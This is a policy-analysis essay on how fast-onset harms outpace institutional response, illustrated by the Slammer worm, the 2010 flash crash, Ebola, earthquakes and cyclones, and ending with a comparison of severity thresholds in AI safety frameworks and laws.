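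The formula H₀ × 2^(T/D) overstates the damage once much of the exposed population has been harmed, because growth slows as fewer people remain to be harmed. Some harms don't grow by doubling at all. An earthquake does most of its damage before anyone can respond, and afterwards the number of rescuers and treatment places matters most.

Stauffer and colleagues treat exponential growth and the ability to overwhelm established response and recovery capacity as common features of the hazards most likely to become global catastrophes. They asked disaster-risk experts which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate to that scale and received 254 usable responses. They combined these with a literature review and two expert consultations, then looked for characteristics that the selected hazards share.

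However, a hazard that arrives quickly doesn't necessarily escalate. The experts were almost evenly split on flash floods, one of the fastest hazards in the catalogue, with 38 saying that such floods could escalate and 39 that they could not. Antimicrobial resistance, which spreads over years, was among the ten hazards with the most agreement, and Stauffer and colleagues say that exponential growth can happen over short or long periods. Their evidence is expert opinion, and for some hazards few experts answered. The unanimous result for international armed conflict, for example, rests on 26 answers. The survey also doesn't estimate doubling times, so it can't show how often growth outruns a response.

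Their account of the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 fits the formula better. The affected countries and the World Health Organization (WHO) were slow to recognise and respond to the outbreak, which had more than 28,000 cases and over 11,000 deaths. The WHO blamed weak surveillance, poor coordination and limited resources, which correspond closely to delays in detection, decision and mobilisation. The outbreak lasted far longer than an earthquake or a flood, but it still spread faster than the institutions responsible for stopping it could respond.

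### The Slammer worm

Computers logged two fast events to the second, leaving unusually precise records. Both show what happens when events move faster than people can act, though neither met Ireri and colleagues' thresholds for severe harm.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take one second. After about three minutes, the worm was probing for new machines to infect more than 55 million times per second. It infected at least 75,000 machines in total, and reached more than 90%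 of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

Slammer was fast because it didn't wait for replies. Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before sending its code. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine could send to random addresses as fast as its internet connection allowed. The fastest machine the researchers observed sent 26,000 packets a second. The worm eventually slowed because its own traffic had filled the networks it was using.

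The doubling formula fits the early spread fairly well. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, Slammer would go from one infected machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate it would reach 360,000 machines in 11.4 hours, and it actually infected roughly that many in 14. If administrators had needed an hour to respond once either worm started spreading, Code Red infections would have roughly tripled by then, but Slammer would have infected almost every machine it could reach.

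*Inside the Slammer Worm*, a journal article on the same research (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), reports that many sites had begun to block the worm's traffic within an hour. Conditions were ideal for a quick response, because the worm's packets were easy to recognise and used a port, a numbered channel for network traffic, that little else depended on. If Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Even so, the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost all the susceptible machines. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, because system administrators could not conceivably respond at that speed.

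The conclusion holds for infection, but less well for damage. Slammer carried no destructive code and caused trouble mainly by flooding networks, which led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and problems with data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The flood continued after the infection was complete, so filters that came too late to stop the spread still relieved the congestion. If the worm had been designed to erase data on arrival, people would have had no useful way to respond.

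In July 2002, a researcher discovered the flaw that Slammer later exploited, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Administrators had about six months to install the patch before the worm appeared, but once it did, it spread too fast for them to filter it.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Automatic defences had a clearer success on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash in US share prices. The crash centred partly on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 of these contracts. By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, according to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

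The report compares "fundamental" buyers and sellers, meaning those who want to change what they hold rather than profit from quick resale. In the steepest part of the fall, the sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* dates this period to the 13 minutes from 2:32 p.m. and reports that sales were 13 times as high as at the same time on the previous three days, while purchases were 10 times as high. Buying had risen sharply but still fell short of selling, much as the hospital with 50 places fell short of its 100 arrivals.

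At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), called Stop Logic, halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover. The exchange had decided in advance what kind of price movement would trigger a halt, so the system could respond almost at once, without waiting for anyone to notice the fall, call a meeting or issue an order.

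CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause restored the missing buying interest by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The regulators explain, in a report partly reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), that a halt gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset their parameters. Five seconds gives a person very little time to reconsider anything, so much of the adjustment was probably automatic too.

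CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the regulators' slides also show the rebound beginning with the pause (SEC, 2010). The recovery may have been about to start anyway, and there is no way to test this. The pause also had limited reach. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, and a second liquidity crisis began at about 2:45 in individual shares, some of which traded at absurd prices. The SEC later worked with the exchanges on a pilot programme of circuit breakers to pause trading in individual securities across the US markets.

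Human institutions worked much more slowly. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the regulators' preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. The findings could help improve the rules for future crashes, but they came far too late to affect this one.

Stauffer and colleagues borrow the term "circuit-breaker" for any action that slows or halts the growth of a disaster. In the doubling formula, such an action temporarily lengthens D, which gives people time to respond. A government can also shorten T by making decisions before a crisis. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends this for AI crises because the scale of harm often depends on how fast people respond. It proposes emergency powers that take effect under preset conditions, and agreements that states draft before they need them. Its example of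 such an agreement is a Montreal Protocol amendment on refrigerant gases, which was ready years before states agreed on it in Kigali in 2016.

Such preparation removes only some of the delay, because people and machines still have to act on a signed agreement. Automatic rules also produce errors. An internet filter that blocks suspicious addresses can cut off machines that aren't infected, and an emergency power that takes effect automatically could restrict people who pose no danger. Chatham House therefore wants judicial limits on any such powers and public scrutiny of them.

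### Suddenness as a relation

Whether a harm is sudden depends on how its onset time compares with the response time of a particular institution, so no fixed number of minutes or days makes a harm sudden. Ten minutes was too little time for administrators to respond to Slammer, while a five-second pause was long enough for the E-Mini market to stabilize.

A harm is sudden for an institution if the response time is longer than the onset time, both measured from the first damage, because most of the damage is done before the response takes effect. If the institution detects the danger before any damage occurs, its detection time is negative, which shortens the response time. A government that learns of an asteroid ten years ahead can take nearly ten years to act and still respond before any damage occurs. For Slammer's infections, the onset time was at most ten minutes and the response time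 for filtering was about an hour, at least six times as long.

A response can also arrive in time but be too small, as when a hospital with 50 places receives 100 patients a day. The evaluator therefore needs to compare load with capacity as well as O with T. A harm overwhelms an institution if the response comes too late or the load exceeds capacity.

The result also depends on the kind of response. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated ways of containing worms like Code Red. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, inform everyone taking part in the defence, and activate the defence, which is close to the definition of T used here. CAIDA's *Reaction times*, slides from the internet research centre where some of these researchers worked, gives the reaction-time limits for one such worm. To keep it to 10% of vulnerable machines after 24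 hours, defenders who blocked the addresses of infected machines had to react within 25 minutes. Defenders who blocked packets containing the worm's code had up to three hours. The second method allows more time because one description of the code works against every copy, whereas a list of addresses needs updating each time the worm infects another machine.

### Is the criterion circular?

An obvious objection is that the criterion is circular if a sudden harm is defined as one that overwhelms people's capacity to respond, because sudden harms then overwhelm that capacity by definition. An evaluator could also wait until a response failed before calling the harm sudden, and the label would then not explain why the response failed.

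A relation isn't circular if someone can measure both sides separately. Whether a lorry is too heavy for a bridge depends on both, but an engineer can weigh the lorry and calculate the bridge's strength before the lorry crosses. An evaluator can likewise estimate O from models and past events, and T from exercises, staffing records and earlier emergencies. The prediction that T will exceed O can then turn out to be wrong.

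In 2002, CAIDA's talk *Fundamental Limits* concluded that future worms could easily spread at rates requiring reaction times "shorter than are feasible". Some of the researchers who later studied the Slammer worm had also predicted very fast worms on theoretical grounds. These forecasts relied on how worms spread and how long defenders need to act, and Slammer confirmed them a few months later.

The objection has more force when an institution is slow by choice. If a government never responds to air pollution, T is infinite, and pollution that kills people over thirty years counts as sudden. The word "ordinary" in Ireri and colleagues' definition helps answer this. T should be the time an institution would need to respond with its existing staff, money and powers under its own procedures, so it shouldn't include years when officials knew about a problem and did nothing.

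*Internet Quarantine* reports that during the Code Red epidemic most affected machines had the necessary fix within 16 days, although thousands still lacked it after six weeks. Patching would probably take longer without a well-known emergency. Still, Slammer's patch had been available for six months, which was ample time for most administrators to install it, and many didn't. By this standard, Slammer was sudden for anyone trying to filter it but not for anyone who could have patched a machine beforehand. The first result is a reason to build automatic filters, and the second is a reason to get people to install patches. An evaluator should therefore name the institution and the response, and set T, before deciding whether a harm is sudden.

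The circularity objection weakens one argument for the criterion. Ireri and colleagues assume that slow harm may be easier to manage. If "slow" only means that institutions can respond in time, the assumption is nearly true by definition and can't justify leaving slow harms out. It is an empirical claim only if speed is measured in hours, days or years. Researchers could then test whether harms with short onset times overwhelm institutions more often than harms of the same size with long ones.

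## Why weak state capacity makes fast harms worse

How quickly an institution can respond depends partly on state capacity, a government's general ability to raise revenue, run an administration, deliver services and enforce rules. Ireri and colleagues claim that weak state capacity makes severe harm worse in two ways. It raises the probability of harm, because fewer barriers stop an attacker from obtaining and using a dangerous capability. It also limits the available mitigations, because agencies that coordinate badly struggle to put safeguards in place even after someone has identified the risk.

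The only citation for the claim that weak states handle harms worse is a CNBC Africa article on weak states and pan-Africanism, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. It also doesn't address speed. A weak state might handle every harm worse than a strong one by the same factor, whether the harm took an hour or a decade, and its weakness would then be no reason to single out sudden harms. Weak state capacity supports the suddenness criterion only if it worsens sudden harms by a larger factor than slow ones.

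### Capacity before the event and during it

Governments reduce harm both before an event and during it. Before an earthquake or an epidemic, they can enforce building codes, inspect dams, vaccinate people and set up warning systems. These measures reduce the chance that the event will hurt anyone, or give people more time to escape. Once the event begins, governments can rescue, treat and evacuate people, or contain whatever is spreading.

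The first kind of capacity takes years to build, but then works without anyone having to make a decision, as a dike does. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, gives the example of the Netherlands, which began its dike-building programme shortly after the constitution of 1849 created a strong central government that answered to a broad share of the population. This is almost the only capacity that matters for the fastest harms, since a badly built house collapses in seconds, too quickly for officials to respond.

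In AI policy, much of this earlier work remains undone. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, think that individual African countries would struggle to respond to large-scale AI risks alone "with the necessary immediacy". They note that recent recommendations allow 12 to 24 months or more for building national AI governance. That is the time needed to create an institution, not the time it would need to respond to a harm, but a country that suffers a harm in the meantime has to manage without it. Wiaterek and colleagues therefore propose a regional task force, which could start sooner because countries would pool their experts. Two of the three also co-wrote the African taxonomy, so their view isn't independent support for it.

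### Two states and the same outbreak

A hypothetical outbreak shows how state weakness and speed interact. It starts with 10 cases among 10,000 people who could catch the disease. A stronger state has an effective response in place after 14 days and a weaker one after 42, and either response stops the spread completely. Cases double at a constant rate, as in the response-time formula, until the response is in place or all 10,000 people have caught the disease.

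If cases double every seven days, they double twice, to 40, before the stronger state responds and six times, to 640, before the weaker one does. The table below shows the results for other speeds.

| Doubling time | Cases in the stronger state | Cases in the weaker state | Extra cases in the weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 days | 1,280 | 10,000 | 8,720 |
| 4.2 days | About 100 | 10,000 | About 9,900 |
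| 7 days | 40 | 640 | 600 |
| 21 days | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| 1 year | 10 | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

Over most of this range, state weakness does more damage when the harm spreads faster. The weaker state's extra 28 days allow 28/D more doublings than in the stronger state, where D is the doubling time in days. That is four more doublings, or 16 times as many cases, when D is 7, but only a third of a doubling when D is 84.

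Response capacity matters most when an outbreak spreads at an intermediate speed. If cases double every day, both states reach the ceiling of 10,000 long before they can act, so the stronger state's greater capacity makes no difference. It also makes little difference if cases double once a year, because both states stop the outbreak at about 10 cases. In this example, the gap between the two states is widest at a doubling time of about 4.2 days, when the weaker state reaches the ceiling just as its response begins.

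The hard ceiling is a simplification. If growth slowed gradually instead, the widest gap would shift to a doubling time of between two and three days, but the overall pattern would stay the same.

The assumption that the weaker state eventually responds is more doubtful. If it never did, even a harm that doubled once a year would reach all 10,000 people in about ten years. Weak capacity can therefore make slow harms much worse too, if the state never acts.

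Ireri and colleagues advise evaluators to apply "implementation probability" discounts, because a state may not act effectively on an identified risk, but they don't suggest any values. Suppose the weaker state has only a 50% chance of responding on day 42, and the outbreak otherwise reaches everyone. With a doubling time of seven days, the expected number of cases rises from 640 to 5,320, the average of 640 and 10,000. In this example, the chance that the state acts at all matters far more than the number of days it takes.

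Poor prevention multiplies the damage further. If such an outbreak starts in one year out of ten in the stronger state and three out of ten in the weaker one, the expected number of cases per year is 4 in the first and 192 in the second, even if both states always respond. This 48-fold difference is the product of a threefold difference in how often outbreaks start and a sixteenfold difference in how large they grow, which correspond to Ireri and colleagues' two claims.

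### What cross-country studies found

Economists have tested the general claim about state capacity using decades of records on natural disasters. The best-known study, *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005), covers annual deaths from disasters in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries did not have fewer disasters than poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. If disasters are equally frequent in rich and poor countries, the difference in deaths must come from what happens when one strikes, including how well buildings hold up and how quickly people are rescued.

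In a later comment, also titled *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Yamamura (2012) disputed Kahn's surprising finding that ethnically mixed countries have fewer deaths. Yamamura found that deaths rise with ethnic polarisation, which is a different measure from the ethnic fractionalisation that economists commonly use. The comment did not dispute Kahn's finding on income.

A related study faces a more serious challenge. Toya and Skidmore (2007) examined disasters in 151 countries from 1960 to 2003 and concluded that income, education, openness to trade, a strong financial sector and smaller government all reduce the damage. Mercer and Reed (2013), in *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters"*, reproduced these results exactly from the original data, but most of the results disappeared when they updated the data and changed the statistical methods.

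A few extreme events could determine the result, because about 40% of the disasters in developing countries killed 20 people or fewer, while one killed 138,865. Mercer and Reed therefore used a method that treats a toll of 1,000 or more as "at least 1,000" and a toll of five or fewer as "at most five". They also allowed for worldwide improvement over time, and in some models compared each country only with itself in other years. None of the five measures of development had a statistically significant link with deaths in any of these models. Mercer and Reed call the link between income and deaths that other studies report "inherently fragile", because income is so closely correlated with the other variables. They did consistently find that economic damage was a smaller share of GDP in richer countries, although the data on damage are less reliable than those on deaths.

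This weakens the case for income more than the case for state capacity. Mercer and Reed measured the size of government by what it consumes, including transfers, which may have little to do with whether it can evacuate a town. Comparing each country with itself also removes the lasting differences between countries, such as Norway and Niger, which account for most of the variation in capacity. When Tol compared countries only with themselves, all his results on state capacity disappeared. He explains that capacity had changed too little over the period to show an effect. Such a result could mean that capacity is irrelevant or that it varied too little for its effect to be detected. In comparisons between countries, however, what looks like the effect of good government can be due to some other difference, such as geography.

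### Disasters that never enter the records

Most of these studies use EM-DAT, an international disaster database that includes an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, causes significant damage, or leads to a declared emergency or an appeal for foreign help. If a levee holds, the flood may never enter the database. The database therefore omits many cases in which prevention worked. Mercer and Reed point out that this would make development look less useful than it is.

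Tol partly solved the problem by adding a second dataset, GAME, which records earthquakes, eruptions, storms, heatwaves, floods and droughts from physical measurements such as wind speed and rainfall, whether or not anyone was hurt. This let him analyze separately whether an extreme event killed anyone and, if so, how many. He measured state capacity by tax revenue as a share of GDP and by the share of that revenue from income taxes, which are harder to collect than duties on trade.

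When an extreme event struck, countries with higher tax revenue were less likely to report any deaths. But among events that did kill people, these countries lost a larger share of their population. Tol attributes this to a larger public sector protecting people from the smaller events, so that those that still do harm are worse on average. Suppose a weak state suffers nine floods that kill 10 people each and one that kills 1,000, an average of 109 deaths per deadly flood. A stronger state prevents all the deaths in the nine smaller floods but none in the largest. Its average is 1,000 deaths per deadly flood, although fewer people die in total.

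Countries that raised more of their revenue from income taxes were better at limiting deaths once an event turned deadly, but they were also more likely to have deaths at all, except in earthquakes. With the EM-DAT data, the results for state capacity were mixed and mostly insignificant. Tol concludes that reducing the chance of being harmed matters more than reducing the harm itself, which favours building capacity before the event.

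Studies that measure the quality of government more directly tend to find that better government reduces harm. *Hurricanes and Health Equity*, a review of research on who suffers most in hurricanes, describes a 2020 study by Tennant and Gilmore of deaths from tropical cyclones in 67 countries. The study used the World Bank's yearly scores for government effectiveness, alongside income, primary school enrolment and infant mortality. Tol lists it among the studies that associate better institutions with less harm. *Role of income and government responsiveness in reducing the death toll* summarises an earlier cross-country study by Raschky that also links stable government to lower losses. But only five of the studies in *Hurricanes and Health Equity*, or 4%, looked at structural causes such as governance and infrastructure, so the evidence on hurricanes in particular is still limited.

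Higher national income alone is a poor substitute for these measures. *Nature, Socioeconomics and Adaptation to Natural Disasters* covers 2,194 large floods in 108 countries from 1985 to 2008 and takes account of each flood's size. Higher income was associated with fewer deaths in developing countries but more deaths in developed ones. It was also associated with fewer floods in developing countries, contrary to Kahn's finding that richer countries have as many disasters as poorer ones.

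The cross-country evidence therefore gives moderate support to the claim that weak states suffer more from disasters. It doesn't show that state weakness does more harm when disasters are faster, because none of these studies tests for that. Tol separately analyses six hazards, ranging from earthquakes, which last seconds, to droughts, which last months or years, but he doesn't test whether capacity matters more for the faster ones. A proper test would compare fast and slow events of similar physical severity in strong and weak states. In the meantime, individual disasters give some idea of how capacity and speed interact.

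### Haiti and Chile in 2010

On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, and on 27 February a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile. The economist Edward Glaeser used the pair to argue that capable governments save lives. Crikey, an Australian news site that quotes him, puts the deaths at about 300,000 in Haiti and 550 in Chile. The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy, because each whole step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32. Crikey understates this difference when it describes the Chilean earthquake as an order of magnitude more powerful.

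Haiti's death toll is disputed. The government put it at more than 300,000, while a report commissioned by the US Agency for International Development estimated between 46,000 and 85,000. Even at 46,000, Haiti lost more than 80 times as many people as Chile.

State capacity can't explain all of that. Magnitude describes the energy released at the source, but damage depends on how hard the ground shakes beneath buildings. The Haitian earthquake was only about 13 kilometres deep and began about 25 kilometres from Port-au-Prince, a crowded capital. The Chilean one was deeper and began off the coast, more than 300 kilometres from Santiago. That distance somewhat understates Chile's exposure, because the fault broke along hundreds of kilometres and shook several cities, including Concepción, very hard. Even so, the ratio of deaths to energy doesn't isolate the effect of government.

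The buildings are better evidence. Chile had experienced many large earthquakes, including the strongest ever recorded, in 1960, and had revised and enforced its building codes over decades. Most of its modern buildings stayed up. Haiti had no effective national building code, and its last comparable earthquake near the capital had been in the eighteenth century. Heavy concrete buildings with little reinforcement collapsed on the people inside. Faster rescue could have saved some of those trapped, but not those who died in the first minute. The main difference in capacity was therefore Chile's enforcement of building codes long before the earthquake.

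The earthquake also destroyed much of Haiti's ability to respond. The presidential palace and most ministries collapsed or suffered severe damage, and the head of the UN mission died when the mission's headquarters collapsed. The two-state example treats response time as fixed, but the earthquake lengthened Haiti's. Speed and weak state capacity can reinforce each other in this way, because a slow harm of the same size would have been less likely to disable so many institutions at once.

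Chile had enforced its building codes for decades, but it failed to warn people properly about the tsunami, which it had to do within minutes. The navy did not maintain a clear warning, and officials told the public that there was no danger of a large wave. The tsunami killed more than 150 people.

### Ebola in 2014

Ebola spreads slowly enough for a response to make a large difference, but cases still grow so quickly that a delay does great harm. Researchers at the WHO estimated in September 2014 that cases were doubling about every 16 days in Guinea, every 24 days in Liberia and every 30 days in Sierra Leone. In the two-state example, four extra weeks at these speeds would make an outbreak about two to three times as large.

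The outbreak began in rural Guinea in December 2013, and the authorities identified it as Ebola only in March 2014. At the doubling rates estimated later, a 12-week delay would have multiplied cases by 7 to 38. By the end of the epidemic, Sierra Leone had recorded more than 14,000 cases, Liberia more than 10,000 and Guinea about 3,800. Liberia and Sierra Leone were still rebuilding after civil wars that had ended about a decade earlier, and all three countries had very few doctors.

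In Nigeria, the outbreak ended after 20 cases and eight deaths. A traveller from Liberia collapsed at Lagos airport on 20 July 2014, and a laboratory confirmed Ebola within days. Health officials set up an emergency operations centre, modelled on one that Nigeria already used against polio, and transferred experienced staff from the polio centre. They traced almost 900 contacts and visited them repeatedly to check for symptoms. In October, the WHO declared the country free of Ebola.

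The contrast supports the idea that a short response time is valuable when harms unfold at intermediate speeds, but it gives much less support to a simple ranking of strong and weak states. Nigeria was richer than the other three countries, but by most measures its government was also weak, and that same year it was losing territory to Boko Haram. It did have a working organisation for one task, with people who knew how to follow infected patients' contacts from house to house.

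Nigeria had other advantages. It learned of the outbreak from a single traveller who arrived by air, whereas the disease had spread unnoticed through villages and across land borders in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Public-sector doctors in Lagos were on strike, so the patient went to a private hospital, where the staff became suspicious and refused to let him leave. Above all, Nigeria had known for four months that Ebola was in the region, while Guinea had no warning. Mali, a poorer country than Nigeria, also had warning and stopped its outbreak at eight cases. Some of the apparent effect of state capacity was therefore due to warning time.

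### How Bangladesh lengthened its warning time

A poor state can sometimes create that advantage. In November 1970, a cyclone drove a storm surge over the coast of what was then East Pakistan and killed at least 300,000 people. Most residents had heard that a storm was coming, but few had a strong building to go to. After the country became independent as Bangladesh in 1971, the government and the national Red Cross society set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which trained volunteers to carry warnings from village to village with flags and megaphones. The country also built raised concrete shelters along the coast. *Where are People Dying in Disasters, and Where is it Being Studied?*, a review of research on cyclone deaths, cites these shelters as a successful intervention.

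Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh fell, although slowly at first. A cyclone in 1991 killed about 140,000 people, when there were still far too few shelters. Cyclone Sidr, in 2007, killed about 3,400 by the official count, after more than a million people had moved to safety. Income per person was still well below $1,000 a year at the time.

A surge still does most of its damage within hours of reaching the coast, but people now learn of it sooner and have somewhere to go. Suppose an evacuation takes 24 hours. If the order comes six hours before the surge, the evacuation finishes 18 hours too late. If it comes 48 hours before, the last people reach the shelters a day early. The government evacuates people no faster in the second case, so the extra 42 hours come entirely from the earlier warning. That warning helps only because volunteers can deliver it and people have shelters to go to.

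The fall in deaths was only partly due to the programme, because the storms also differed. Sidr came ashore close to low tide and near a large mangrove forest, which absorbed some of its force, while the 1991 cyclone arrived at high tide near a major city. Forecasting had also improved around the world, and foreign donors had paid for many of the shelters.

Better forecasts explain only part of the difference. In May 2008, less than six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis hit the Irrawaddy delta in neighbouring Myanmar and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. India's meteorologists had warned Myanmar about two days ahead. Bangladesh was also poor, but when it received the forecast for Sidr, it could use a network of volunteers and shelters to evacuate people. Myanmar had no comparable network, and people in the delta had little experience of such storms.

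### Is "weak state" too coarse?

Nigeria and Bangladesh suggest an objection to the idea that weak state capacity makes fast harms worse. A state may be able to trace contacts but unable to police its roads, so calling its capacity "weak" hides the differences that decide how a particular harm unfolds. Capacity also varies within a country. *Role of income and government responsiveness in reducing the death toll* describes work by Besley and Burgess on Indian states, which share a national government. The state governments responded better where flood damage was greater and where more people read newspapers. Readers who know about a flood can punish politicians who ignore it, and counting officials or ambulances doesn't measure that pressure.

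The same problem appeared during COVID-19 in countries with far more resources. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness. Both later had some of the highest death rates among rich countries. Vietnam ranked 50th, but it closed its borders and traced contacts early, and recorded 35 COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

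These comparisons need some care, because Vietnam's population was younger and the country lost tens of thousands of people in 2021, when a more contagious variant arrived before most adults had been vaccinated. The United States and the United Kingdom also used their scientific and financial strength to develop and buy vaccines within a year, but they were weak at the early response, which had to happen within days. In March 2020, infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days, so they grew three- to fivefold with each week that ministers waited, and laboratories and hospital beds could do little to make up for that.

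The speed of the virus explains part of this failure. In the two-state example, the stronger state loses its advantage when the harm happens too fast for even that state to respond in time. COVID-19 initially spread too fast for governments that would have contained a slower disease such as Ebola. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that a generally strong state can be slow to decide, but not that capacity doesn't matter.

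Researchers also disagree on how to measure a state's general strength. Tol's two tax measures often give opposite results. Tax revenue reflects what a government can collect, but some states with little tax revenue have plenty of money from oil. The World Bank's effectiveness scores combine surveys and expert assessments, so they partly reflect reputation. If experts lower a government's score because it handled a flood badly, a study that uses the new score to explain deaths in that flood will be partly circular. Scores from before the disaster avoid this problem, though they may miss recent changes.

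A general index of state capacity is still useful as a first guess when an evaluator knows nothing else about a country, because states that can't collect taxes or enforce rules tend to have trouble with many tasks at once. But the guess can be badly wrong, as it would have been for Nigeria in July 2014. The variables that Ireri and colleagues suggest, such as enforcement and coordination, also describe a whole state. An evaluator would learn more by asking how long a specific agency takes to confirm an unknown disease or shut down a water supply, and how likely it is to act at all.

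When nobody can act in time, improving the response may be the wrong investment. Ireri and colleagues cite a case study of Rwandan health care to support the view that relying on human intervention is often unsafe where resources are scarce. They recommend fail-safe designs, which default to a harmless state when the people or the power supply fail. For instance, an AI system that controls medicine doses could stop and hold the last safe setting when it loses its connection to a supervisor. Such a design protects patients equally well in strong and weak states, provided someone has checked beforehand that stopping is safe.

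## Definitions that count deaths and dollars

The suddenness criterion is used alongside a scale threshold. This is a cut-off in deaths, injuries or money that doesn't explicitly mention time. Many definitions of severe harm use only a scale threshold, with cut-offs ranging from 50 deaths to a quarter of humanity.

### The figures in use

The highest cut-offs come from research on global catastrophic risk, the study of threats to civilisation as a whole. According to Sundaram and Mani, whom Ireri and colleagues cite, the field has three main definitions of a global catastrophe: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, the death of 10% of the world's population, and the death of 25%. With about 8.2 billion people alive today, the two percentages come to roughly 820 million and 2 billion deaths.

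Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks on a five-level severity scale. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The "severe" level extends up to 1 million deaths but covers losses of only $100 million to $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore falls between the two levels in the paper's summary of the scale.

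OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same economic figure but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. The definition may soon change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI still used the framework on 1 September to classify a new model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

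OpenAI has a much lower threshold for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and with EU rules. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would exceed this threshold but fall well short of the one in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

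SB 53 itself counts serious injuries as well as deaths. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does too, and when the legislature passed it in 2025, its threshold was 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. New York later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, so Ireri and colleagues' figures describe the original version.

Their threshold for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also out of date. They report it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, but version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Separate compliance documents cover the thresholds in laws such as SB 53. Anthropic's summary of two later versions (Anthropic,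 2026) mentions no change to this definition, though the latest version made minor changes in terminology.

In a 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They deliberately left the threshold unspecified and said that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide whether a particular harm is severe.

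The last column of the following table divides the economic threshold by the number of people, taking "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion.

| Source | People | Money | Limit on time or events | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk research | 10 million deaths, or 10% or 25% of the world's population | $10 trillion (with the 10 million deaths) | None | $1 million |
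| Saeri and colleagues, top level | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Within five years | $100,000 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition | $100 million |
| Anthropic | No figure | No figure | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | No figure | None | None |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | 5% of a country's annual GDP | Suddenness, as a separate condition | Varies by country |
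| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | None | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident | $20 million |

### What a number makes possible

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria concern a company's risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, in terms of both the probability and the severity of harm. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. An explicit tolerance also lets people see when a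 company has relaxed its standards. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

A law clearly becomes less strict if its cut-off rises from 50 deaths to 100, but the effect of Anthropic's change of definition is harder to judge. The destabilisation of global systems sounds much worse than thousands of deaths, but an outsider can't tell how much worse, or whether a cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would count as destabilisation. This matters less than it might seem, because Anthropic ties its safeguards mainly to what a model can do, such as help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons.

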